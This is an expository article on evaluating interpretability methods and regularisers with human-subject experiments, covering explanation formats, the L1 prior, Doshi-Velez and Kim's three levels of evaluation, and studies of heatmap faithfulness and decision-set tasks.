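# Human-subject experiments as evidence for choosing interpretability methods and regularisers

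## Explanations, regularisers and three ways to evaluate them

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a predicted chance of default. Training sets the function's numerical parameters so that its outputs match past examples. Some trained models are small enough to read, but others have millions of parameters, and nobody can follow by hand how they turn an input into an output. Interpretable machine learning is the study of models and methods that let people understand a model's outputs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace its roots to regression modelling more than 200 years ago and to rule-based learning in the 1960s. Most methods that work on any type of model are recent.

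A designer who wants people to understand a model has many methods to choose from, and often chooses by a computed score, such as the number of rules. The designer can instead run a controlled experiment, giving people the explanation, setting them a task and measuring how well they do. How much the designer can conclude from the experiment depends on what the participants saw and what they had to do with it.

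### Explanation formats

Here, an explanation is information that a person receives about why a model gave an output or how the model works in general. The same lending model could come with either kind.

| Format | What an applicant or loan officer might see |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | A chart of questions: "Income above £40,000?" If yes, "Any missed payments?" If no, approve. |
| Decision set | "If income is above £40,000 and there are no missed payments, approve. If savings exceed the loan, approve." |
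| Feature attribution | Income +0.30, missed payments −0.45, age +0.02 |
| Counterfactual | "With an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have received the loan." |
| Similar examples | Past applicants with nearly the same record, and whether each one repaid |
| Written reasoning | "The income is adequate, but two missed payments last year point to a high risk, so decline." |

In a decision tree, each branching point tests a condition and each endpoint, or leaf, gives a prediction. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, and the model predicts "approve" if at least one of them applies. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that the leaves of any decision tree also form a decision set. The two formats can therefore express the same content, and only how well readers perform with each can show which is easier to use.

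Feature attributions come from tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to one output. For an image, the scores are displayed as a heatmap, or saliency map. Rudin and colleagues compare a saliency map to an estate agent who says only that the roof and backyard determined the price of a house. An agent who uses similar examples, showing comparable houses and how their roofs and yards affected their prices, has explained more.

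The counterfactual row adapts an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the output would have been different with different values for certain variables and everything else unchanged. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. The applicant learns what to alter but nothing about the model's internals, so the format is more useful to an applicant who wants the loan than to an auditor. The last row, written reasoning, is ordinary prose from a language model. It is the easiest format to read, but the prose is not guaranteed to match the model's computation.

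### Simple models and explanations added afterwards

A model that is simple by design, such as a small decision tree, needs no separate explanation, because a person can read the tree that computes the output. For a large neural network, a second method has to produce the explanation after training, which raises the question of faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model's output.

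Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that these added explanations can never be fully faithful, because a fully faithful explanation would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs closely while relying on a feature the model does not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depends on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, which most risk scores of this kind use, so a model that includes race could match the scores closely even if COMPAS does not use race.

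Rudin recommends using models that are simple by design wherever the stakes are high, and denies that this generally reduces accuracy. A three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. The case is strong for tables of meaningful features but weaker for images, sound and text, where Rudin and colleagues grant that neural networks do better and propose networks with more readable parts instead. Rudin also argues about faithfulness, pointing out that an explanation that agrees with the model nine times in ten is wrong one time in ten. This does not show whether a person decides better or worse with that explanation than without it.

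This distinction affects how experimental results should be interpreted. If participants do well with a small tree, that is evidence about the model itself, but participants given an added explanation may understand the explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

### Regularisers

A designer can get a simple model by restricting training to one family, say trees with at most ten leaves, or by adding a penalty to the training objective. That penalty is the regulariser. Training then searches for the model M with the smallest value of

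L(M) + λ Ω(M)

Here the loss, L(M), measures how badly M fits the training data. Ω(M) increases as M becomes harder to understand, in the designer's judgement, and λ sets how much weight Ω(M) gets relative to L(M). Suppose L is the share of training cases that a decision tree gets wrong, Ω is its number of leaves, and λ is 0.01. An extra leaf is then worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point.

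Rudin and colleagues describe algorithms that solve this problem. On Monk 2, a standard test dataset, one of them found a tree with 9 leaves that was right on 73.15% of new cases. An older method, which adds branches one at a time and never revises them, produced a tree with 16 leaves that was right on 69.44%. Simplicity did not reduce accuracy here, because the older method had not searched for the best tree. Ω can also be more complex than a simple count. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) fit a decision tree that imitates a neural network, and penalise the network by the average number of yes-or-no tests the tree needs to reach an output.

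Statisticians have another way to read the formula. A prior, p(M), is a probability distribution that records how plausible each model is before anyone looks at the data D. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model after seeing the data is proportional to p(D | M) p(M). Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log p(M | D) = −log p(D | M) − log p(M) + constant

If the loss L(M) is −log p(D | M) and the prior is p(M) ∝ exp(−λ Ω(M)), the right-hand side becomes L(M) + λ Ω(M) plus a constant that does not depend on M. The model that minimises this penalised objective is therefore the most probable model given D under that prior.

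The textbook case is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of a linear model's coefficients: Ω(β) = Σ |βⱼ|. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, built a regression method on it and gave the derivation. Putting this Ω into the prior yields, for each coefficient,

p(βⱼ) = (λ/2) exp(−λ |βⱼ|)

which is the Laplace, or double-exponential, distribution. It has a sharp peak at zero, and training under it sets some coefficients to exactly zero. In the simplest case, where the inputs do not overlap in what they measure, the lasso moves every coefficient the same distance towards zero and stops there. If the distance is 0.5, coefficients of 3 and 0.4 become 2.5 and 0. A penalty on the squared coefficients (L2), which corresponds to a normal distribution, shrinks both by the same proportion and keeps both. In Tibshirani's example, a regression on eight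 clinical measures from men with prostate cancer, the lasso kept three.

Tibshirani calls the sparser models interpretable, but the paper's simulations measure prediction error and the number of zero coefficients, and involve no human readers. Reading the regulariser as a prior shows that two different beliefs can lead to the same formula. A statistician may prefer three coefficients to eight because most of the measures probably have little to do with the outcome. More patients' records would help test that belief, since it is about prostate cancer. A designer may prefer three because people follow short formulas more easily, which is a belief about people that patients' records cannot confirm. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) openly adopt the second reading in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. Their p(M) represents how easily people can use the model, and they estimate it from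 human responses.

There is reason to doubt that any single Ω captures what people find interpretable. Rudin and colleagues defend sparsity for tabular data with the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, but they question whether an image classifier would be interpretable just because it used only a few pixels. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. In their own simulations, the best model by one measure of simplicity could rank far down by another. Wu and colleagues warn that the usual penalties do not guarantee better interpretability. The doctors' preference is weak evidence about understanding, since they may have liked trees that contained what they already knew. But it is reason enough to treat "shorter is easier" as a hypothesis, and a designer who chooses an Ω relies on some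 hypothesis of this kind.

### Interpretability where the problem is incomplete

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Because this definition depends on human understanding, counting a model's leaves or coefficients is not enough to show that it is interpretable.

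They think a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if long study and use have given people grounds to trust it. Software that sorts mail by postal code is one example. Explanations are needed, they argue, when the designers have not managed to specify the whole problem. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Sensors may leave a missile's position uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and include it in their calculations, whereas incompleteness is something the calculations leave out. A clinical system might optimise cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. A lender might want a fair model but have no formula that covers every bias it would object to. Training cannot optimise a criterion that is missing from the objective, so somebody has to look at the model's reasons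 and judge whether the omission has done harm.

It is debatable which systems need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim say aircraft collision avoidance does not. Rudin and colleagues take the opposite view of self-driving cars, arguing that even a very reliable car would pose a problem if it crashed and no reason for the crash were available. The two positions may be closer than they look, because a demand for reasons after an accident is a requirement that an accuracy target leaves out, and so counts as incompleteness. In that case, though, a good record is not always enough to make explanation unnecessary.

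If people need explanations because designers could not formalise everything that matters, then a formula that scores the quality of explanations may also leave out something that matters.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep. Application-grounded evaluation keeps all or most of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, and researchers check whether the diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how much an explanation from another human would have helped. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive, since doctors' time is scarce.

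Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but gives them a simplified version of the real task. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Lay people can do this, so samples can be larger. Researchers can also vary one feature of the explanation at a time, as they did in later experiments on decision sets. But the simplified task differs from the real one, so a nurse who can predict a model's output may still not notice when that output is wrong.

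Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. It relies on a proxy metric, a computed score that stands in for usefulness to a reader. For example, a researcher might use sparsity as the proxy and show that a new algorithm produces sparser models than its rivals at the same accuracy.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments on people have validated the class of models or the regulariser. They allow exceptions where a method is still immature or where experiments on people would be unethical. Outside those cases, a designer who knows that method A gives sparser models than method B has a reason to choose A for its readers only if an earlier experiment found that people do better with sparser models. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open how closely that experiment must resemble the new use, though they propose a matrix with real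 tasks on one axis and methods on the other as a way to find out.

### An early test on people

Some researchers had tested a model's interpretability with human subjects well before this taxonomy existed. A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes without being given a list of themes. Each theme, or topic, is a probability distribution over words, and readers usually see only the most probable words. Researchers had long assumed that the topics meant something to people, but they scored the models on held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to documents outside its training data.

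In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) checked the assumption with a word-intrusion test. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. Participants saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. Given dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, nearly everybody picks apple. If the topic has no recognisable theme, participants can only guess. The score is the fraction of participants who find the intruder.

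The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, did each set of tasks. The correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together, predicted the words of unseen documents best in five of the six comparisons, but people scored its topics lowest. Across the models, those with higher likelihood on unseen documents tended to get lower human scores. One topic from another model contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight participants took "taxis" for the intruder.

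Chang and colleagues acknowledge that in a model with correlated topics, the intruder may come from a closely related topic and fit in rather well, so a low score need not mean an incoherent topic. But the correlated model generally did worst on their other task too, in which participants read a document's title and opening sentences and picked, from four topics, the one that the model had not assigned to it. This gives the finding some independent support. A designer who wanted lay readers to browse by topic would have had reason to pick latent Dirichlet allocation, the simpler model that usually did best on word intrusion, even where its predictive scores were lower.

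## Why computed metrics need to be checked against people

The correlated topic model predicted unseen documents best, but its topics made the least sense to readers. The same could happen with any proxy metric. Designers provide explanations so that people can use them, for example to catch a mistake or contest a refusal, but a proxy metric measures some property of the explanation rather than what people manage to do with it. Finding out whether a better score goes with a more useful explanation therefore requires data from people.

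### Testing the argument

Not every explanation has users in this sense. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) exempt research on model internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding. Such a finding has to be true, but a loan officer need not be able to follow it. Most methods are meant to help somebody, but the claimed benefit is often vague. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues report that researchers do not agree on what saliency maps are for. A developer looking for a bug and a radiologist looking for a tumour need different things from a heatmap, so nobody can call it useful without naming the task.

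Sparsity is plainly different from usefulness. Faithfulness is harder to separate from usefulness, because a false account of the model seems bound to mislead, but it is calculated without any readers. In the deletion test, a program blacks out an image's pixels, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. A steep fall suggests that the heatmap identified the pixels that mattered. Other metrics measure how much the heatmap overlaps with a region that ought to matter, such as a box that somebody drew around the object. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two kinds of metric can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

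An explanation can be right about the model and still be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention counterfactuals that would require a person to change their age, and a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but does not help with the diagnosis. An explanation also does not always need to be perfectly faithful. Summaries of a model often give up some accuracy to be readable, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the task.

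The link between a computed metric and people's understanding needs to be tested by experiment even when it seems obvious. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a brief text in the reader's own language can be confusing, yet many of the papers it reviewed took a method to be explainable because its output was concise or in ordinary language. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022), written by specialists in metrics, recommends testing every metric it discusses against a user experiment. Experiments are also needed when proxies disagree about which model is best, as they did in Lage and colleagues' simulations, because another calculation cannot settle which proxy to follow.

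### How often researchers run the check

Suh and colleagues worked with a research librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. A narrower search, for papers whose titles or abstracts also mentioned some form of human testing, left 253. Three people scored each of these. They set aside 16 as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109, and found one in the remaining 128, which is 0.7% of the original total. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives 126, which comes to the same percentage.)

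The true share is almost certainly higher. The team read only the 253 papers and counted every other paper as having no human test. A paper entered that group only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned "a user study" but used none of the listed phrases. Baer and colleagues' abstract, which reports a user study with 200 people, would fail the search for this reason. The search would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text.

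Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share of papers with a human evaluation at 7%. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested its explanations on users. That is nearly thirty times their own figure, though the two samples differ. The 18,254 papers they counted also include some that need no test on users, which lowers the share. For example, some explanations help scientists discover principles they can then check directly. Suh and colleagues think such cases are a small minority. They also counted human evaluations of any quality, which raises the share. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and in many, participants were asked little more than whether they found the method explainable.

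Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). According to its answers, 11% of the papers claimed a user study and 56% claimed an experiment on faithfulness. The questions covered only what the papers claimed, not the quality of the studies.

To check the model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. The sample was also spread over 20 different questions, so only about one of the checks concerned user studies. Because user studies are rare, even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one in twenty of the papers without a user study, nearly five of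 the eleven percentage points would be spurious. The share stayed between 9% and 11% at all six meetings they covered, which makes random error an unlikely explanation, but a consistent misreading would produce the same pattern.

The choice of conferences also lowers the figure. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common. When they applied the same questions to one computer-vision and one language-processing conference, the share was 19% to 20%. A tenth to a fifth is therefore a more believable estimate for technical conferences than 0.7%. That range is still consistent with *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of 97 papers that evaluated explanations with people, which calls such evaluations "rather sparse".

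### The dispute over foundations

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that user studies are missing because the field built its methods before agreeing on what they should achieve or how to tell whether they had achieved it. As a result, they say, findings do not build on one another. Of the 617 papers, 77% offered a new method as their main contribution, while 11% claimed to define interpretability or explainability formally. They also surveyed 34 people who had used methods that explain an already trained model. About 53% had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited the rigorous research behind it. About 44% had not known how to check the quality of an explanation.

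They consider three objections. One is that many existing methods are broken, so it would be better to try others than to build a theory around them. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, not theorems about current ones. This seems to answer the objection.

Another objection is that new methods give practitioners insights they can use now, even if nobody has justified the methods rigorously. Moshkovitz and colleagues call this short-sighted, because clear principles would prevent wasted effort and lead to larger advances later. That is a prediction, and their own survey gives the objection some support, since 44% of respondents said the method had helped them significantly and another 32% said moderately. The researchers warn that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners in earlier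 research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

The last objection is that deep learning had working methods well before it had any theory of them. The reply to this one is more convincing. Developers of neural networks could tell whether a change helped by checking accuracy on shared benchmarks. Explainability has had no comparable measure, so trial and error can't show which changes help. Experiments on people could provide one, though Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt that a single benchmark would suit every task and every kind of user.

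### An experiment that varied faithfulness

A direct test of the link has to vary how faithful an explanation is and nothing else about it. Earlier experiments had compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, in tasks such as identifying birds, where participants could partly rely on what they saw in the images. Baer and colleagues wanted to include intermediate levels of faithfulness and use a task in which nobody had prior knowledge. They simulated both the data and the model because the true explanation of a real model is unknown.

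The 200 participants, recruited online, looked at curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Every curve had random ups and downs plus one planted feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The feature took up 15% of the curve's length and could be anywhere along it. It did not stand out, because the random peaks and valleys were about the same size. A heatmap over the curve showed where the AI had supposedly found its evidence, but participants still had to work out what to look for there.

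The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw heatmaps centred on the planted feature. For the other three groups, the researchers slid the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature, but kept its colours and smoothness the same. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 without. The table gives their accuracy on the final 20, where guessing averages .500.

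| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Faithfulness affected participants' accuracy, which was .146 lower with 70% correct heatmaps and .165 lower with 55% correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The result for 85% correct heatmaps was inconclusive. Accuracy was .066 lower than with fully correct ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017. Baer and colleagues had counted a drop of .10, or two extra errors in 20 predictions, as one that matters, and the interval includes both a larger drop and no drop at all. This is unfortunate for designers, because existing explanation methods could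 plausibly differ by this much.

Participants' accuracy hardly changed between the 70% and 55% heatmaps, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of .10. They interpret this as evidence of a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which more heatmap errors do no more damage. A simpler explanation is available, because participants with 70% heatmaps were already close to guessing and their accuracy could fall only another .044 before it reached chance. In an easier task, where people still did fairly well with a 70% heatmap, going down to 55% might lower their accuracy considerably.

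Participants' scores also varied widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, which have a perfect faithfulness score, fewer than half of the participants (23 of 51) predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs correctly, and many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

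After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers with correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, and 2 named no pattern. Nearly half of this group therefore predicted the AI well but did not correctly describe what it was responding to. Baer and colleagues caution that abstract shapes are hard to put into words. A single open-ended question cannot show whether these people held a wrong theory, in which case forward simulation overstated their understanding, or only lacked the words, in which case the written question understated it.

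This experiment suggests that a large loss of faithfulness may leave readers unable to predict a model, so faithfulness is worth measuring. It does not justify choosing one method over another because it scores a few points higher. It also does not show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none, since every group saw a heatmap. The simulated errors were all sideways shifts of a single region, while real methods may scatter their errors or repeat the same one. Baer and colleagues add that nobody knows where current methods would fall on their scale, because the value depends on the metric.

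### Correlations between scores and human performance

Other researchers have tested whether heatmaps from real methods help people more when they score better on computed metrics. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a classifier had labelled images correctly. Participants saw each image with the classifier's label and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, two methods that do well on computed metrics. The images came from ImageNet, which covers many everyday categories, and from a set of dog breeds.

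Participants' accuracy correlated weakly at best with three metrics that score how well a heatmap matches a human-drawn box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

These numbers are evidence against the three metrics, but only weak evidence about faithfulness. A box shows where the object is, which need not be where the classifier found its evidence. If a classifier recognised huskies by the snow around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow and get a poor score. Participants could also often tell whether a picture showed the animal on the label without needing a good heatmap. And the researchers calculated the correlations only on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the correlations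 cannot show whether a better heatmap helps people catch a mistake.

In another of their comparisons, one group saw heatmaps from a program that highlights the most prominent object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. These participants were right on 72.1% of ImageNet trials, compared with 72.6% for those who saw Grad-CAM, and the difference was not statistically significant. So a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier did about as well in this task as one calculated from it. Participants who instead saw the three most similar training images with the same label reached 76.1%. On the dog breeds, however, accuracy was lower with the similar images (57.2%) than with only the confidence score (61.7%).

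Baer and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Kares and colleagues, who showed each of 168 graduates in information or communication technology heatmaps from one of three methods. Participants used the heatmaps to estimate how often the classifier was right about a given class of images. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven computed metrics, but participants who saw Grad-CAM made the best estimates. Their estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Within a single method, some metrics were better for images on which people's estimates were worse.

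This experiment cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness either, because the heatmaps also looked different. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation's over none. All participants could see the original photograph above the heatmap, but those with Grad-CAM did not have to match the two mentally, and that alone might explain their lead. Baer and colleagues make the same criticism of all the correlational studies, including one by Colin and colleagues that also found no clear link. Each study compares whole methods, which differ in appearance, sparsity and complexity as well as in faithfulness. A designer with similar users and a similar task could reasonably choose Grad-CAM over the other two based on Kares and colleagues' results, but would not know which of its properties to preserve in a new method.

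### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Proxy metrics are convenient. A researcher can recompute one on thousands of images after every change to a method, and anybody with the same code and data can repeat the calculation. Baer and colleagues paid 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in total, which is affordable once but not for every version of a method under development. Critics of user studies add that people are biased and that representative samples are hard to find. Suh and colleagues reply that the standard benchmark datasets have the same faults and researchers use them anyway. Their reply is a good reason to run human experiments, but metrics are still convenient.

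A more important defence is that people are poor judges of faithfulness. Readers can tell whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful to the model, which they cannot see. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, discusses methods such as Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture and needs no training data. Somebody who sees a neat outline of a bird will naturally conclude that the model looked at the bird, even if the method would have traced the same outline for any model.

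A computed check can show whether a heatmap depends on what the model learned, which viewers' satisfaction with the heatmap cannot show. The researcher replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers and produces the heatmap again. If the heatmap does not change, it did not depend on anything the model had learned, and *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, counts the method as unreliable.

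In experiments on people, too, ratings of explanations did not always match performance. In Baer and colleagues' 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were little better than guesses. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, performance differed significantly between methods, but trust and satisfaction did not. An experiment that asks people how satisfied they are will therefore favour convincing explanations, some of which may be false. Moshkovitz and colleagues are particularly concerned about generative models, whose written explanations can sound coherent without reflecting how the model behaves. They want human experiments to measure task performance rather than whether users find an explanation plausible or faithful.

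Measuring users' performance only partly protects against explanations that are persuasive but unfaithful. If a model is right 90% of the time and its users, working alone, are right 70% of the time, an explanation that persuades them to accept every output would raise their accuracy to 90%, even if it misdescribed the model. This is a reason to check faithfulness separately, by computation, before testing an explanation on people.

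Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, Moshkovitz and colleagues want a proxy validated in experiments on people, separately for each task, before researchers rely on it. A metric that tracked people's performance on a task could then be used for routine comparisons on that task, though they do not think it could replace human experiments altogether. Few metrics have come close to meeting this standard so far. In Kares and colleagues' data, only the deletion test and a measure of overlap with the object tracked people's estimates in the expected direction without contrary results elsewhere, and each did so for only two of the three methods.

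## What participants are asked to do and what is measured

A metric validated on one task may fail on another, so researchers first have to decide what participants will do and which ability the task should test.

### Understanding as several abilities

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) describe understanding a system in terms of what a person can do with it. They distinguish six groups of abilities, using the example of a system that ranks job applicants. Recognising means correctly identifying an output, for instance that an applicant came tenth. Assessing means judging whether that ranking is inadequate or unreasonable, and predicting means anticipating how the system will rank a new applicant. Intervening means knowing what to change, in the application or in the system, to get a desired result. Explaining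 means putting into words what produced the ranking, and designing means being able to specify such a system from scratch. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment on designing.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but people can have them without the earlier ones. Someone who knows nothing about hiring might be able to explain how the system computed a ranking without knowing whether the ranking was reasonable. People can also predict a system's outputs without being able to explain them. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some people predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern. Which ability matters depends on the user. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to assess one output, whereas a developer who wants to make the system fairer has to intervene.

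*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) objects to reducing understanding to competence. It defines understanding as a compressed and accurate mental model, and treats abilities only as signs that somebody has one. This objection matters less to experimenters than it might seem, because Speith and colleagues do not claim to define understanding, and both accounts treat abilities as evidence of it. But the paper adds that people without understanding fail erratically, which is a reason to test participants on varied and unfamiliar inputs.

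### Six tasks

| Task | What the participant sees | What stays hidden | What counts as success | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Two explanations | Often, which method produced each | No right answer; researchers count votes | None directly; it records a preference |
| Forward simulation | An input and an explanation | The model's output | Matching the output, even if the output is wrong | Predicting |
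| Verification | An input, an explanation and a suggested output | Whether the suggestion fits the explanation | A correct yes or no | Predicting |
| Counterfactual simulation | An input, its output, an explanation, and either a change or a desired output | The new output, or the change needed | The correct new output, or a change that works | Predicting or intervening |
| Finding errors | Outputs and explanations | Which outputs are wrong, or what fault the model has | Flagging the error or naming its cause | Assessing or explaining |
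| Decision with advice | A case, the model's advice and perhaps an explanation | The right answer | The right decision | Assessing, plus knowledge of the subject |

A forced-choice task can have a right answer if participants choose between models. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw three image classifiers that gave the same outputs for five images but different explanations, and picked the classifier they expected to be most accurate on other images. The researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers produced more reasonable explanations, so picking the classifier with the most plausible explanations was a good strategy. It might have failed if the images had been selected differently.

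In forward simulation, it matters whether participants can still see the explanation when they predict the model's output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), participants first study images with the model's outputs and explanations, then predict the outputs for new images without explanations. If the explanations were still shown, participants could score perfectly just because an explanation gave away the answer, as "two missed payments point to a high risk" would. Baer and colleagues could leave their heatmaps on screen because a highlighted region did not indicate the class. Removing the explanation tests whether people have learned something general about the model, but it is less like the work of a loan officer who has an explanation for every application.

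Researchers who study whether participants can find a model's error need to know what the error is. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a classifier that used the background to tell huskies from wolves. Researchers asked participants whether they trusted the model, both before and after showing them explanations. A fall in trust suggests that participants noticed a problem, but not that they found the right one. Researchers can run a stricter test by building the fault into artificial data and checking whether participants name the feature responsible.

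In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) separate an explanation's effect on people making decisions with advice from the best performance anyone could achieve with that explanation. If even an ideal user could not decide better with the explanation, it lacks useful information, and a clearer layout will not help. If an ideal user could do much better but participants do not, they are failing to use information the explanation contains.

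### One loan rule in three tasks

Suppose a lending model consists of three lines, and declines anyone to whom none of them applies:

1. Approve if income is above £40,000 and there are no missed payments.
2. Approve if savings are larger than the loan.
3. Approve if there is a guarantor and at most one missed payment.

Dana earns £45,000, has missed one payment, has £3,000 in savings and a guarantor, and wants to borrow £10,000. In forward simulation, the participant predicts what the model will do. Line 1 doesn't apply because of the missed payment, and line 2 doesn't apply because of the savings, but line 3 applies, so the model approves.

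In verification, the participant reads that the model approved Dana and says whether this fits the rules. The participant can confirm it by finding one line that applies. Confirming "decline" for another applicant would require ruling out all three lines, so the work involved depends on which answer the researcher suggests.

A counterfactual question might be whether the output would change if Dana missed a second payment. The participant has to know which line produced the approval, see that it no longer applies, and check that no other line would approve her. The model would then decline. If Dana's income fell instead, the output would stay the same, because line 1 did not produce the approval.

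Doshi-Velez and Kim use "counterfactual simulation" for the reverse task, in which participants say what must change to produce a desired output. If the guarantor withdrew and the model declined Dana, saving more than £10,000, borrowing less than £3,000 or finding another guarantor would each reverse the decision, but earning more would not. Speith and colleagues class this reasoning as intervening, while the question about a second missed payment tests only predicting. Two experiments on "counterfactual simulation" may therefore measure different abilities.

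Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave participants all three tasks (simulation, verification and counterfactual), using decision sets about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In the counterfactual task, participants judged whether one change to the input would alter the correctness of a recommendation. They took about 9 to 21 seconds longer per question than in simulation, depending on the experiment, and their odds of answering correctly were 31% to 82% lower. Verification also took longer than simulation, perhaps because participants had to check two recommended items each time. But the same kinds of complexity tended to slow people down on all three tasks, so a designer comparing two decision sets might reach the same conclusion with any of the tasks.

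### Accuracy, time and ratings

An accuracy score means little without knowing how well people do without explanations. Colin and colleagues divide participants' accuracy after training with explanations by the accuracy of a group trained without them, so 80% against 60% gives 1.33. The highest possible ratio depends on how accurate the group without explanations is. On a set of leaf images, that group reached 78.6% in the last session, so perfect predictions would have scored only 1.27. If the group had been guessing between two classes, the ratio could have reached 2. A lower ratio on one set of images therefore does not necessarily mean that the explanations were less useful.

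Accuracy can also fail to reflect real differences in difficulty. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and analysed only those who had passed a set of practice questions. None of the kinds of complexity they varied had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but several affected response time. They think the effects appeared in response time because of their instructions, since participants could avoid mistakes by working more slowly.

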